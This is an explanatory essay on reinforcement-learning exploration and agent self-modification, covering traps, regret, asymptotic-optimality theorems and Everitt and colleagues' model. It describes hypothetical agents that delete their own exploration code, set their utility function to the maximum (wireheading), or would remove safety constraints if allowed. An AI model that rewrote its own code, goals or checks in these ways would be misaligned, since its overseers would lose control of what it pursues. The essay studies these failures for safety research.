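# Exploration and self-modification: how an exploring agent can lose the ability to explore

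## What it means for an agent to explore and to change itself

An agent that learns by trial and error must sometimes take actions whose results it cannot predict, which computer scientists call exploration. In most settings a bad trial does little harm and the agent learns from it, but a trial that alters the agent's own program can stop it from exploring again. Suppose a program administers a computer by issuing commands, and occasionally tries one it has never used. One of these commands rewrites the program so that it never tries an unfamiliar command again. From then on it uses only the commands it already favours. It will not discover a better command, or one that restores its old code, because either discovery would require trying something unfamiliar.

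The agent in this case lost the ability to explore by accident, but an agent can also remove that ability on purpose. If it calculates that its trials lose more reward than they gain, and it has access to its own code, it may delete the instruction to make them. Research on these two failures comes from reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards), the theory of idealised agents that reason by probability, and decision theory for agents that reason about themselves. These fields share a few basic terms.

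### Policies, rewards and beliefs

An agent receives observations from its environment and responds with actions. Its *policy* is the rule that maps everything it has seen so far to its next action. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) defines an agent by its policy alone. The paper defines the agent's *belief* as a function that assigns probabilities to the next observation, given the history so far and the agent's action.

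A policy in this sense already includes learning. If a program tries a command twice, gets nothing from it and drops it, its behaviour has changed but its policy has not, because the same rule gives a different answer when applied to a longer history. The policy changes only when a different rule replaces that one. Everitt and colleagues point out that the standard algorithms of reinforcement learning revise their choices all the time without ever changing their policy.

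A *reward* is a number that the agent receives after an action, and its aim is to collect as much reward as it can over time. Most theories give later rewards less weight by multiplying a reward k steps ahead by γ^k, where the *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of γ = 0.99, at which a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it is 15 steps ahead and 0.84 if it is 17. At γ = 0, only the next reward counts. The discount factor can also be read as the agent's chance of surviving each step. On that reading, an agent that acts ten times a second with γ = 0.95 survives about two seconds on average, so a loss that begins an hour from now hardly counts.

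In a simple example, an agent has two options. The familiar one gives a reward of 0.6 every time. The agent has never tried the other, and believes there is a 25% chance that it always gives 1 and a 75% chance that it always gives 0.2. It therefore expects an average reward of 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.4 from the unfamiliar option. Because this is less than 0.6, an agent that only exploits what it knows will never try it.

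But one trial would reveal which option is better. The trial loses 0.2 on average, the difference between 0.6 and 0.4. In return, there is a 25% chance of gaining 0.4 on every later step, an average gain of 0.1 per step. With γ = 0.9, these gains add up to 0.1 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0.9, far more than the loss. With γ = 0.5, they add up to only 0.1, so the agent should skip the trial. The break-even point is γ = 2/3. The exploration-exploitation tradeoff is this conflict between using what one knows and finding out more. How an agent should resolve it depends on its beliefs and on how much it values future reward.

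### Three common ways to explore

An agent that always takes the action that looks best can get stuck on a worse one, even in an easy problem. In *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) simulated such an agent with three options that give a reward of 1 with probability 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and otherwise give nothing. The agent starts with an estimate of 0.5 for each. If it tries the worst option first and is rewarded twice, its estimate for that option rises while the other two stay at 0.5. Further tries pull the estimate towards the true value of 0.7, which is still above 0.5, so the agent keeps choosing the worst option.

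The simplest remedy is *ε-exploration*. At each step the agent takes a random action with a small probability ε, and otherwise takes the action that looks best. With two options and ε = 0.1, it picks the worse-looking one 5% of the time, no matter how much worse it looks, and this rate stays the same unless the designer changes ε.

*Thompson sampling*, first proposed in 1933 for dividing patients between two treatments in clinical trials, makes exploration depend on the agent's uncertainty. The agent draws a hypothesis at random, favoring those it considers more likely, and takes the action that would be best if that hypothesis were true. In the two-option example, it tries the unfamiliar option with 25% probability. After trying it once, the agent has no uncertainty left, so it always draws the same hypothesis.

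An agent can also explore for the *value of information*, the expected gain in later decisions from what an action reveals. It adds this gain to each action's immediate reward and takes the action with the highest total, as in the calculation with γ above.

How much these differences matter depends on how much the agent already knows. Russo and colleagues describe an agent that has had 600 successes in 1,000 tries with one option, 400 in 1,000 with a second, and two in five with a third. ε-exploration randomly tries the second option as often as the third, although the second has almost no chance of being the best. Thompson sampling picks the three options with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18.

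The methods also differ in whether exploration is a separate part of the code, which matters for an agent that can edit its own code. ε-exploration contains an *exploration step*, a clause that sometimes overrides the choice of the apparently best action. Anyone with access to the code could remove that clause and leave the rest intact. An agent that explores for the value of information has no such clause, because it tries an unfamiliar option when it calculates that doing so is its best action. Thompson sampling falls in between. It has no separate clause, but its random draw can lead to an action that the agent's beliefs, taken together, rank lower.

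### How an agent can change itself

Textbook reinforcement learning places the agent outside its environment, and the two interact only through actions and observations. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game. He may press a button just to learn which game he is playing, but nothing in the game can alter his brain. Emmy lives inside the world she acts on and is made of the same sort of parts as the rest of it, so her actions can change how she thinks. Any program that runs on a real computer is in Emmy's position.

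*Self-modification* is an action that changes the policy the agent will follow afterwards. An obvious example is an agent editing its source code. Everitt and colleagues cite the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that can rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite will be beneficial. They also count a Mars rover that damages its computer by running into a rock, since the accident changes the rover's policy even though nobody planned it. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, point out that the effects range from harmless, as when an agent edits code that never runs, to fatal, as when it crashes its own program.

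Leike and colleagues also built a small test in which an action changes how much the agent explores. The agent crosses a grid to reach a gold coin worth 50. On the way it can drink a flask of whisky for an extra 5, but drinking sets its exploration rate to 0.9, so it makes mostly random moves and takes far longer to reach the gold. As with the command in the opening example, a single action resets the agent's exploration rule from then on, though the whisky makes it explore too much rather than too little.

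Engineers now use self-modification deliberately. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a procedure in which each trial is a self-modification. The procedure turns a hypothesis about one of the agent's limitations into a task to make one focused change to the software that runs the agent. Every modified version starts from the same parent, so a bad change spoils only that version and leaves the parent available for the next trial. The instructions also forbid changes to the tests and to the logic that governs the agent's evolution. The program in the opening example had neither protection. It experimented on its only copy, and the experiment could change the code that did the exploring.

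A feature of an agent is *reflectively stable* if the agent, when free to rewrite itself or build a successor, would approve only successors that also have the feature. Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Reflective stability* gives the example of a satisficer, an agent that accepts any result that is good enough. A satisficer would approve of another satisficer as its successor, but it might also approve of an agent that always seeks the best result, since that agent's results would be good enough too. Satisficing is therefore not reflectively stable. An agent that cares only about paperclips will build only successors that share this goal, so the goal is reflectively stable even though it isn't worth having.

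Stability matters even if designers never intend to let an agent edit its own code. In *Seeking Collaborators* (2024), a call for researchers to work on these questions, Demski argues that if a system would remove its safety constraints given the chance, its designers are in effect fighting it and have to keep denying it that chance. The same holds if an agent would prefer to remove its exploration rule.

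### Losing exploration by accident and on purpose

In an accidental loss, the agent stumbles on a harmful change while exploring. ε-exploration is especially prone to this because it chooses some actions at random, regardless of what they do. *Musings on Exploration*, an essay on decision theory, lists some actions that an agent had better not explore, including launching a nuclear arsenal and overwriting its own source code with random bits. Even a small risk at each step adds up. Suppose that an agent has a hundred commands, that one of them destroys its ability to explore, and that ε is 0.1. The chance of randomly picking that command is one in a thousand at each step. The chance of picking it at least once is 63% over 1,000 steps and more than 99% over 5,000. If nothing the agent does afterwards can recover the lost value, it is in what theorists call a trap.

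More careful exploration does not by itself remove the danger. An agent that explores for the value of information weighs only the consequences it can foresee. If its beliefs leave out the possibility that a command changes the agent, it will not consider that change when deciding whether to run the command. Everitt and colleagues conclude that an agent that ignores the effects of self-modification is indifferent between keeping its policy and replacing it, and so may damage itself.

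An agent can also give up exploration deliberately, without any bad luck. Suppose that the agent with two options has tried the unfamiliar one and now believes that it gives a reward of 0.2, which is 0.4 less than the familiar one. Under ε-exploration with ε = 0.1, the agent will still pick the unfamiliar option on 5% of its steps and lose 0.4 each time, an average of 0.02 per step. With γ = 0.9, the expected losses from now on add up to 0.2. If the agent can edit its own code, it therefore expects to gain 0.2 by deleting the exploration step.

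In this case the agent is right, since it has nothing left to learn. But suppose it misread the result of its trial, and the option's reward is really 1. Its calculation would be the same, so it would still delete the exploration step. It would then forgo 0.4 on every later step, even though further random trials could have exposed the error.

Everitt and colleagues see this as a real risk for agents that correctly foresee their own changes. Because ε-exploration and Thompson sampling typically lower expected reward, they write, such agents "may self-modify into non-exploring agents". *Musings on Exploration* makes the stronger prediction that any agent with an exploration step would probably remove it as it matured. One commenter on the essay disagreed, arguing that an agent has no reason to remove exploration if it is useful and the agent can recognise this. The second condition can fail.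 The agent that misread its trial would have benefited from more exploration, but given its beliefs it had no reason to think so.

The obvious way to protect against the accident is to give the agent better knowledge of how its actions affect its own program. But that knowledge also allows the agent to see that it would benefit from deleting its exploration, so preventing the accident may lead to deliberate deletion. Accidents happen to only some agents, but deliberate deletion follows from an agent's beliefs and decision rule, so it will occur in every agent that shares them and has the same access to its code.

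What must a decision procedure take into account for its exploration to be both safe and lasting? Either goal is easy to achieve alone. An agent that never explores will have no exploratory accidents, and an agent whose actions cannot affect its exploration step will keep exploring, whatever else its trials destroy.

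## Losing one round and losing the future

The harm an exploratory action does depends on what the agent can still earn afterwards. Suppose an agent earns 1 per round for 1,000 rounds, and in each round exploration has a 0.001 chance of picking a bad action. If a bad action loses only that round's reward, the expected loss over the whole run is 1,000 × 0.001 × 1 = 1, so the agent collects 999 on average instead of 1,000.

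Now suppose that the bad action ends all reward from that round on. The agent earns a reward in round t only if it has avoided the bad action in every round up to and including t, which has probability 0.999^t. The sum 0.999 + 0.999^2 + … + 0.999^1000 is about 632, so the expected loss is about 368. The agent explores as often as before and is just as likely to pick the bad action. As with the program that had one destructive command among a hundred, the chance that it does so at least once in 1,000 rounds is 63%. But when it does, it now loses the reward of 582 rounds on average.

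The gap grows with the length of the run. Over 10,000 rounds, mistakes that lose one round each still reduce the agent's reward by only 0.1%, while a mistake that loses all reward from then on reduces it by 90% on average. Discounting narrows the gap. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 per round forever is worth 100. Mistakes that lose one round each reduce this value by 0.1, and the risk of losing all reward from then on reduces it by about 9. At γ = 0, both kinds of mistake reduce the value equally.

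### Exploring another player's behaviour

The same contrast appears when an agent explores how another player behaves and that player remembers the agent's moves. In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Suppose an agent plays this game repeatedly against the same opponent, has cooperated so far, and defects once to see what happens.

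The opponent may be playing *tit-for-tat*, cooperating in the first round and then copying the agent's previous move, or *grim trigger*, cooperating until the agent defects once and then defecting forever. If the agent cooperates again in the next round and then responds as well as it can, it earns the following points in each case.

| Opponent | Before the defection | Round of the defection | Next round | Each later round |
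|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 3 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Grim trigger | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 |

Against tit-for-tat, the agent gets 5 + 0 instead of 3 + 3, a net loss of 1 point. Against grim trigger, the best it can do from then on is to defect as well, which leaves it 2 points worse off in every later round. If exploration makes the agent defect in a random 1% of rounds, then over 1,000 rounds it loses about 10 points against tit-for-tat and about 1,800 of a possible 3,000 against grim trigger.

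Many opponents fall between these extremes. Chakraborty and Stone (2008), in *Online Multiagent Learning against Memory Bounded Adversaries*, tested their learning algorithm against an opponent that defects if the agent has defected in any of the last k rounds. With k = 1, this is tit-for-tat. To restore cooperation, the agent must cooperate through k rounds of retaliation and earn nothing in any of them, so it loses 3k − 2 points in total from a single defection. With k = 10, that is 28 points. But if fewer than about 1.5k rounds remain, the agent scores more by continuing to defect than by restoring cooperation. In a game of 1,000 rounds, the agent therefore loses as much from an early defection that brings 700 rounds of retaliation as from one that brings retaliation forever.

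An agent might take this risk because its opponent might cooperate whatever the agent does, in which case the agent could defect every time and earn 5 per round instead of 3. In *Exploration and Adaptation in Multiagent Systems*, Carmel and Markovitch (1997) found that exploration can significantly improve the results of an agent that learns models of its opponents in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

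Whether a trial is worthwhile depends on what other strategies the opponent might be using. Suppose that in a game of 100 rounds, the agent defects in the first round, cooperates in the second while it watches the reply, and then acts on what it has learned. If the opponent always cooperates, the agent gains 198 points compared with cooperating throughout. If the only other possibility is tit-for-tat, the agent risks losing 1 point, so the trial is worthwhile if the chance that the opponent always cooperates is at least about 0.5%. If the only other possibility is grim trigger, the agent risks losing 197 points, and the minimum chance rises to almost 50%.

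As Chakraborty and Stone point out, no learner can play optimally against both grim trigger and unconditional cooperation unless it can restart the game. The two opponents behave the same as long as the agent cooperates, so it can only tell them apart by defecting. But once it has defected, it can never again have lasting cooperation with grim trigger. Some agents can in effect restart the game. For example, an auctioneer who sells to a succession of similar bidders can apply the lessons from one sale to the next, where the new bidders have no history with the auctioneer.

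A careful agent can at least include the danger in its calculation. Carmel and Markovitch (1998), in *How to explore your opponent's strategy (almost) optimally*, designed an agent that explores for the value of information. It keeps a probability distribution over models of its opponent and judges each action by its long-run effects. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, this method did better than the other exploration methods they tried. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier (2003), in *Coordination in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, worked out a similar calculation for several agents that learn at once. Their agent considers an action's immediate reward, what it reveals about the environment and the other agents, and how it will change the other agents' later behaviour. They criticise earlier methods that pursued the best joint outcome no matter how much reward was lost in finding it. Such methods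 may make sense if only the average reward over an infinite future matters, because a finite loss doesn't change that average, but not for an agent that discounts future rewards.

In their survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, Albrecht and Stone (2017) list safe exploration of other agents as an open problem that had received little attention since the late 1990s. Looking ahead is infeasible in complex settings because the computation grows exponentially. They also note that researchers designing an experiment usually know in advance what it costs and what outcomes it can have, while an agent probing another agent usually does not know how much it could lose in the long term. If the agent in the example above had never considered that the other agent might be playing grim trigger, it would have expected to lose 1 point by defecting and gone ahead.

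### Ergodic environments and round-by-round scores

An environment is *ergodic* if the agent can get from every state to every other state, possibly through many others. The repeated prisoner's dilemma is ergodic against a tit-for-tat opponent, because the agent can always restore cooperation. It is not ergodic against grim trigger, because no sequence of moves restores cooperation after one defection. An ergodic environment has no traps, since the agent can always return to where it was, though this may take a long time.

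Much of reinforcement learning theory assumes ergodicity, which means roughly that an agent can recover from every mistake. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) argue that this simplification is more dangerous than most. An algorithm that wrongly assumes noise follows a bell curve usually does only slightly worse, but one that wrongly assumes ergodicity may fail catastrophically, because the assumption rules out catastrophes.

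Chakraborty and Stone's own algorithm shows why the assumption matters. In situations it has not yet seen, the algorithm predicts that the opponent will do whatever suits the agent best, and this optimism draws it towards those situations. They prove that it converges to the best possible play if the opponent's behaviour makes the game ergodic. If not, the algorithm may cut itself off from part of the game and converge to the best policy for the part it has learned. Against grim trigger, its optimism would lead it to try defecting and then settle for 1 point per round.

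The usual way of scoring such algorithms can hide this kind of loss. Researchers often measure an algorithm by its *regret*, the amount by which a better choice of actions would have improved its result. The standard version measures how much more the agent would have earned in each round by playing some other action, with everything before that round left unchanged. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, object that this describes an impossible situation, because the opponent reacts to the moves the agent really made even though the agent is supposed to have played different ones.

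They construct an opponent for which standard regret doesn't capture the harm done by the agent's first move. Any algorithm has some action that it plays in the first round with a probability p greater than zero. If the agent plays that action, the opponent makes it lose 1 in every later round, whatever it does. If the agent starts with any other action, it never loses. The standard regret is zero in both cases, because within each round every action would have had the same result. Yet with p = 0.5 and 1,000 rounds, the agent loses about 500 on average because of its first move.

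An algorithm can even keep its regret low by provoking the opponent. Arora and colleagues describe one that finds an action after which the opponent always makes every option as bad as possible in the next round, and then keeps playing that action. Its regret soon stops growing because the alternatives in each round are as bad as its own choice.

The measure can also penalise good play. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, consider two players who both use tit-for-tat and so cooperate throughout. With the payoffs above, each earns 3,000 points over 1,000 rounds. But each has a standard regret of 2,000, because defecting would have earned 5 points instead of 3 each round against the other player's actual moves. If both players try to minimise this regret, they end up defecting.

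Arora and colleagues instead propose *policy regret*, which compares the agent's result with what it would have got by playing differently from the start, taking into account how the opponent would have reacted. This measure captures the harm done by an opponent that punishes a first move forever. Because such an opponent is possible, no algorithm can keep policy regret low against every opponent. If the opponent remembers only the last m rounds, the agent can do better by repeating each action for a block of more than m rounds, so that for most of the block the opponent is reacting to that action alone. If an algorithm's standard regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds T, this technique gives it a policy regret that grows as T^(2/3), so its average policy regret per round still shrinks to zero.

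Liu and colleagues note, however, that an early deviation can change play long afterwards even if each player looks back only a few rounds. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other copies the defection in the next round, and the first copies it back in the round after that. They continue to take turns defecting and average 2.5 points a round instead of 3, although each remembers only one round. Liu and colleagues propose a measure of regret that accounts for such chains of reactions, and prove that without limits on the players' memory, this regret also grows in proportion to the number of rounds in the worst case.

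*Musings on Exploration* raises a similar objection to decision theories built on logical inductors, which are algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical statements and improve them over time. These theories score each round separately instead of adding up utility over all rounds. An action that ruins every later round therefore looks no worse than one that ruins a single round.

### Exploring less and less over time

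An obvious compromise is to explore often at first and then less and less. To test this, we return to the program with a hundred commands, one of which destroys its ability to explore, and assume that it explores by picking a command at random. The table shows the chance that exploration has picked the destructive command at least once, counting from the second step, for a constant exploration rate and for rates that fall as 1/t and 1/t^2, where t is the step number.

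| Exploration rate at step t | By step 5,000 | By step 1,000,000 | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.3% | almost 100% | 100% |
| 1/t | 7.8% | 12.5% | 100% |
| 1/t^2 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.6% |

The last column depends on whether the exploration rates add up to infinity. At a rate of 1/t they do, because the sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit, though very slowly. The chance that the agent does not explore at all between step 2 and step n is 1/2 × 2/3 × … × (n − 1)/n, which equals 1/n and so shrinks to zero as n grows. The same holds from any later starting point, so the agent always explores again. Each exploratory step has a 1% chance of picking the destructive command, so the agent eventually picks it, as long as the command stays available. This happens even though the share of steps on which the agent explores falls to zero, a pattern that decision theorists call density-zero exploration.

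By contrast, the sum 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … never exceeds 0.65. At a rate of 1/t^2, there is a 50% chance that the agent never explores after the first step. If it has reached step 1,000, the chance that it will ever explore again is 1 in 1,001. The agent is therefore unlikely to fall into the trap, but the table applies equally to any other command. If one of the hundred commands is far better than those the agent already uses, the chance that random exploration ever finds it is also 0.6%. If a command's results vary, the agent may need more than one try to recognise that the command is better. An agent with this schedule is close to having a non-exploring policy from the start.

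"Eventually" can also be a very long time. At a rate of 1/t, the agent makes only about 13 exploratory steps in its first million, and about 20 in its first billion. It would need roughly 2 × 10^30 steps to have a 50% chance of picking the destructive command, which would take about 60 trillion years at a billion steps a second. If half of the commands were destructive, a handful of steps would be enough. We can therefore infer little about the danger within a real machine's lifetime from the fact that the rates add up to infinity. That danger depends on how common the traps are and how much the agent explores early on.

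Even a rate of 1/t may be too low to learn everything. Cohen and colleagues point out that some features of an environment may appear only at ever longer intervals. Suppose that a useful command works only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The exploration rates at those steps are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, which add up to 1, and there is a 29% chance that the agent never explores at any of them. A slower decline would help in this case but not in general. For any rate that falls to zero, some opportunities are so rare that the rates at those steps add up to a finite number, and the agent may miss them all. A constant rate would avoid this problem, but it also leads the agent to run the destructive command within a few thousand steps.

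### Why an agent that must learn everything will try everything

Cohen and colleagues prove that no method of exploration, however clever, can learn everything worth knowing and still avoid the traps, for a precise meaning of "learn everything". They consider every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, and they do not assume that the agent can undo its actions. They chose such a broad class because the real world is not a small set of fully visible states, so a danger that arose only in simple models might disappear as AI advances.

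Rewards in this setting lie between 0 and 1. The *value* of a policy at a given moment is the discounted average of the rewards it can expect from then on, given the history so far. It also lies between 0 and 1, and a value of 1 means the highest possible reward forever. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment of this class, the difference in value between the best policy and its own shrinks to zero with probability 1. It is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if the average of this difference over time shrinks to zero, so the agent can keep making mistakes as long as they become rare.

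Both values are measured from the agent's current position. If an agent falls into a trap where every action earns 0 forever, the best policy from there also earns 0, so the agent now counts as optimal. Similarly, an agent that has provoked grim trigger and earns 1 point per round by defecting is doing as well as it still can. Low regret would be a much higher standard, since it requires doing nearly as well as was possible from the beginning. Researchers already knew that agents designed to meet this higher standard in ergodic environments fall into traps where traps exist. Cohen and colleagues show that the lower standard leads to a similar outcome.

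Their proof needs one assumption, called "No Heaven", which is that no course of action in the agent's true environment brings the agent's value towards 1. A value near 1 would mean almost the highest possible reward from then on. Many environments satisfy this assumption, such as one that gives the full reward in every second round, where the value stays near one half.

Under this assumption, they prove that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent tries everything. For any procedure that a computer could follow, any recognisable situation that keeps recurring, and any number of steps, the agent will, with probability 1, follow that procedure for that many steps from that situation infinitely many times.

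The proof works by contradiction. Suppose the agent uses some command 50 times and then never again, although it keeps having the chance. Now imagine an environment that is identical to the real one until the 51st use of the command, after which it gives the highest reward forever. Because the agent never uses the command a 51st time, its experience is the same in both environments. In the imagined one, the best policy has a value of 1 whenever the command is available, since one more use would secure the highest reward forever. The agent's value stays below 1 by a fixed margin, because it receives only the rewards of the real environment, which contains no heaven. But a computer could simulate the imagined environment, so if the agent is asymptotically optimal, the gap between its value and the best policy's must shrink to zero there too, which is a contradiction. The same argument applies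 if the agent stops after any other number of uses.

One of the three researchers ran into this problem as a child, when he wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely, but it bothered him that he could never find out without jumping, and that he might be missing out enormously. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to test the possibility by jumping, and keep testing it for as long as it could.

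The main theorem states that, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible to the agent. An event stays accessible if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed procedure would cause the event with at least a certain probability. The agent tries every procedure infinitely often, including this one. If each attempt has at least a 0.001 probability of causing the event, the chance that it has not happened is at most 37% after 1,000 attempts and 0.005% after 10,000, and keeps falling towards zero. A similar theorem holds for weakly asymptotically optimal agents, except that the event may remain accessible in situations that become ever rarer.

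Now let the event be the agent's destruction. Either the agent is destroyed, or it reaches a point at which it has no real chance of causing its own destruction. Cohen and colleagues call an agent in the second position "incapacitated", reasoning that a person or an autopilot that could not destroy itself even if it tried would have lost most of its normal abilities. They deliberately leave the definition of destruction open. It could mean that all future rewards are 0, or that the agent's actions no longer affect its observations or rewards. A command that replaces the agent's program fits the second definition, because the choices the old policy would have made no longer have any effect. The theorem therefore covers the program that accidentally deletes its own exploration.

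The word "incapacitated" overstates the proof, which shows only that destruction becomes inaccessible. This need not be bad for the agent. The paper acknowledges that nobody would call a chess program incapacitated because it cannot destroy itself. The same is true of an agent whose designers have permanently blocked its access to every dangerous command. The paper's interpretation is more convincing for an agent with broad powers in the physical world, since almost any power to act includes some power to harm oneself.

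The theorem also covers more sophisticated ways of exploring than random choice. Cohen and colleagues discuss three designs that earlier work had proved asymptotically optimal. One is a version of Thompson sampling that follows each randomly drawn hypothesis for longer and longer periods. Another, BayesExp, explores whenever it expects to learn more than a threshold amount, which it lowers over time. The third, Inq, is more likely to explore the more it expects to learn. All three try everything, even in environments where the No Heaven assumption fails.

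Cohen and colleagues tested these designs in a simulated 10-by-10 grid. Dispensers at least five moves from the start gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. Each cell also had a 20% chance of containing a trap, and an agent that entered one received a reward of −30 at every step from then on. Over 20 runs, the asymptotically optimal agents kept exploring until they fell into traps. A fourth agent, Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor that knows where the traps are, and it received more reward than the other three.

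The theorem sets no limit on the wait, which, as with the rate of 1/t, could in principle be longer than any machine will run. The wait was short in the simulation because traps were common. The theorem applies only to learning agents that must approach the best possible performance in every computable environment, however far-fetched. A Bayes-optimal agent does not have to meet this requirement, and it may stop exploring once it judges that another trial is not worth the risk.

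### What counts as a trap depends on the hypotheses

The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy argues in a comment on *Musings on Exploration* that whether something is a trap depends on how one organises one's uncertainty, as well as on the environment. In Kosoy's example, action A has a 70% chance of leading to heaven and a 30% chance of leading to hell, while action B has a 50% chance of each. If these chances are part of how the world works, A is the better choice and there is nothing more to learn.

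But one can also describe the same situation as uncertainty about which of several deterministic worlds the agent is in. A leads to heaven in some of these worlds and to hell in others, and so does B. The agent cannot find out which world it is in without choosing, and it cannot take its choice back. Let heaven be worth 1 and hell 0, and suppose that the outcomes of A and B are independent. An agent that knew which world it was in would reach heaven 85% of the time, failing only where both actions lead to hell. An agent that does not know can reach heaven at most 70% of the time, by choosing A. The agent's beliefs, choice and prospects are the same under both descriptions, but under the first it has done as well as possible by choosing A, while under the second there is a 15% chance that A has led it to hell when B would have led it to heaven.

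Kosoy also gives an example from physics. Suppose quantum events look random but actually follow a deeper, deterministic theory. A strategy that is optimal for someone who knows only quantum theory might then seem "suicidal" to someone who knows the deeper theory.

*Musings on Exploration* argues that an agent that understands something of how the world works can usually recognise a trap in advance from evidence elsewhere. For example, small tests show that nuclear weapons are dangerous, so nobody needs to launch an arsenal to find out. Kosoy replies that this will not always work, because some hypotheses make the same correct predictions until a critical moment, and no earlier evidence can tell them apart. Some experiments may also be dangerous and have no safe substitute.

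The theorem of Cohen and colleagues compares the agent with the best policy in each environment separately, so an environment in which the 51st attempt leads to heaven counts as much as any other. An agent that weights its hypotheses by probability can decline the 51st attempt because heaven is too unlikely to be worth the risk. Kosoy concludes that designers cannot realistically hope for an agent that will almost certainly deal with every trap, but they can aim for one that acts optimally given their own beliefs about the world.

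Averaging accounts for the danger of exploration but does not remove it. The expected loss of 368 in the 1,000-round example is an average, and it is the same whether we treat the risk of an accident as pure chance or as ignorance about which world the agent is in. An agent that acts on such averages will count that loss against exploring if its beliefs include the possibility that a trial can end all later reward.

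## Why an agent that foresees its own changes may delete exploration

An agent that weighs the risk of losing all later reward can decline a dangerous trial. If it can also rewrite its own policy, it can install one that never explores again. Whether it does so depends on how it evaluates changes to itself. Everitt and colleagues modeled an agent that picks its next policy at every step, and proved which ways of evaluating the future lead to harmful changes.

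### A model in which every action names the next policy

In this model, an action has two parts. The *world action* is what the agent does to its surroundings, such as running a command or moving a chess piece. The other part is the name of the policy that will choose the next action. For example, if the current policy picks "run the backup, then continue with program B", the environment responds with an observation, and program B chooses the next pair. A policy that always names itself is called *non-modifying*.

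The text of a program can serve as the name of a policy. Some policies must go without a name. A policy assigns an action to every possible history, so if actions could name every policy, the set of policies would have to be larger than itself. The agent can still act well, because Everitt and colleagues prove that one can always add a name for an optimal policy.

The agent can install any named policy at any step without penalty. This deliberately exaggerates the power any real program has over itself. If an agent with unlimited access to its own code would make only harmless changes, an agent with less access has fewer chances to do damage.

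Two other assumptions matter more for exploration. First, the agent knows which policy each action will install, unlike the program that tried an unfamiliar command. Leike and colleagues noted in 2017 that researchers had mostly not studied the case where an agent must discover such effects by acting. How learning algorithms handle that case is a separate question. Second, the model assumes that observations and rewards depend only on world actions. This excludes an opponent that reads the agent's source code and punishes it for its policy instead of its actions.

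The model replaces rewards with a *utility function* u, which gives each history a number between 0 and 1. The agent tries to maximise the discounted sum of these numbers, which is at most 1/(1 − γ), or 10 when γ = 0.9. Rewards are a special case in which the utility of a history is the last reward received. In a second version of the model, an action names the next utility function instead of the next policy. The agent can then change its goal, which also changes its behaviour.

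### Three ways to value a change

Suppose an action replaces the current policy π with π′, or the current utility function u with u′. Let h′ be the history after that action and the next observation, and let E be the average over possible observations, weighted by the agent's beliefs. The value of the action is the utility of the next step plus γ times V, the value of everything that follows. Everitt and colleagues compare three versions of this formula.

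| Agent | Value of the action | Utility function that judges the future | Policy expected to choose later actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | E[u′(h′) + γV^π(h′)] | New | Current |
| Ignorant | E[u(h′) + γV^π(h′)] | Current | Current |
| Realistic | E[u(h′) + γV^π′(h′)] | Current | New |

The formulas look similar but can give very different values. Suppose an agent earns 0.6 per step with γ = 0.9, so keeping its current policy is worth 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6. It considers taking its usual world action in the current step while installing a policy that will earn only 0.2 per step, which is worth 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2. The realistic formula values this change at 0.6 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.4, so the agent rejects it. The ignorant formula gives 0.6 + 0.9 × 6 = 6, the same value as making no change, because it assumes that the old policy will keep choosing the actions.

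The agent could also consider a new utility function that gives every history a 1. Under the hedonistic formula, this change is worth 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, the highest value possible. The realistic formula still uses the old utility function. If the changed agent would stop trying and earn 0.2 per step under the old function, the change is again worth only 2.4.

Theorem 14 in the paper generalises the hedonistic case by showing that, in any environment, a policy that keeps selecting the constant utility function is optimal by the hedonistic formula. In the paper's example, a chess program enters its moves as text and discovers that the interface also accepts a command to set its utility function to 1. After running the command, the program has no reason to play well. At worst it becomes what Everitt and colleagues call a survival agent, which tries only to stay in its satisfied state. Exploring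 to improve its chess would be pointless, since no discovery could raise a utility already at its maximum.

Theorem 15 covers the ignorant agent. If two policies differ only in which successor they name after some history, they take the same world action at that step. The ignorant formula also predicts the same world actions afterwards, so it gives both policies the same value. An ignorant agent is therefore indifferent to replacing its policy, and whether it damages itself may depend on how its program breaks ties.

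### Why a realistic agent makes only harmless changes

Theorem 16 concerns an agent whose first policy, π_1, is optimal by the realistic formula. Let π_t be the policy the agent is running at step t, after any number of changes, and let h be the history it has reached. The theorem states that

Q(h, π_t(h)) = Q(h, π_1(h)),

where Q is the realistic value of an action, judged by the original utility function. In words, the latest policy always picks an action as good as the one the original policy would have picked.

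The proof goes one step at a time. Suppose the policy at step t acts optimally and could install a successor that would act worse than π_1 after some observation. The model requires the agent to give every observation, including this one, a probability above zero. In all other cases the successor can at best equal π_1, since π_1 is optimal. Installing the successor therefore has a strictly lower expected value than installing π_1, so an optimal policy will not do it. The policy at step t + 1 must then also be optimal, and the same reasoning applies to the step after that.

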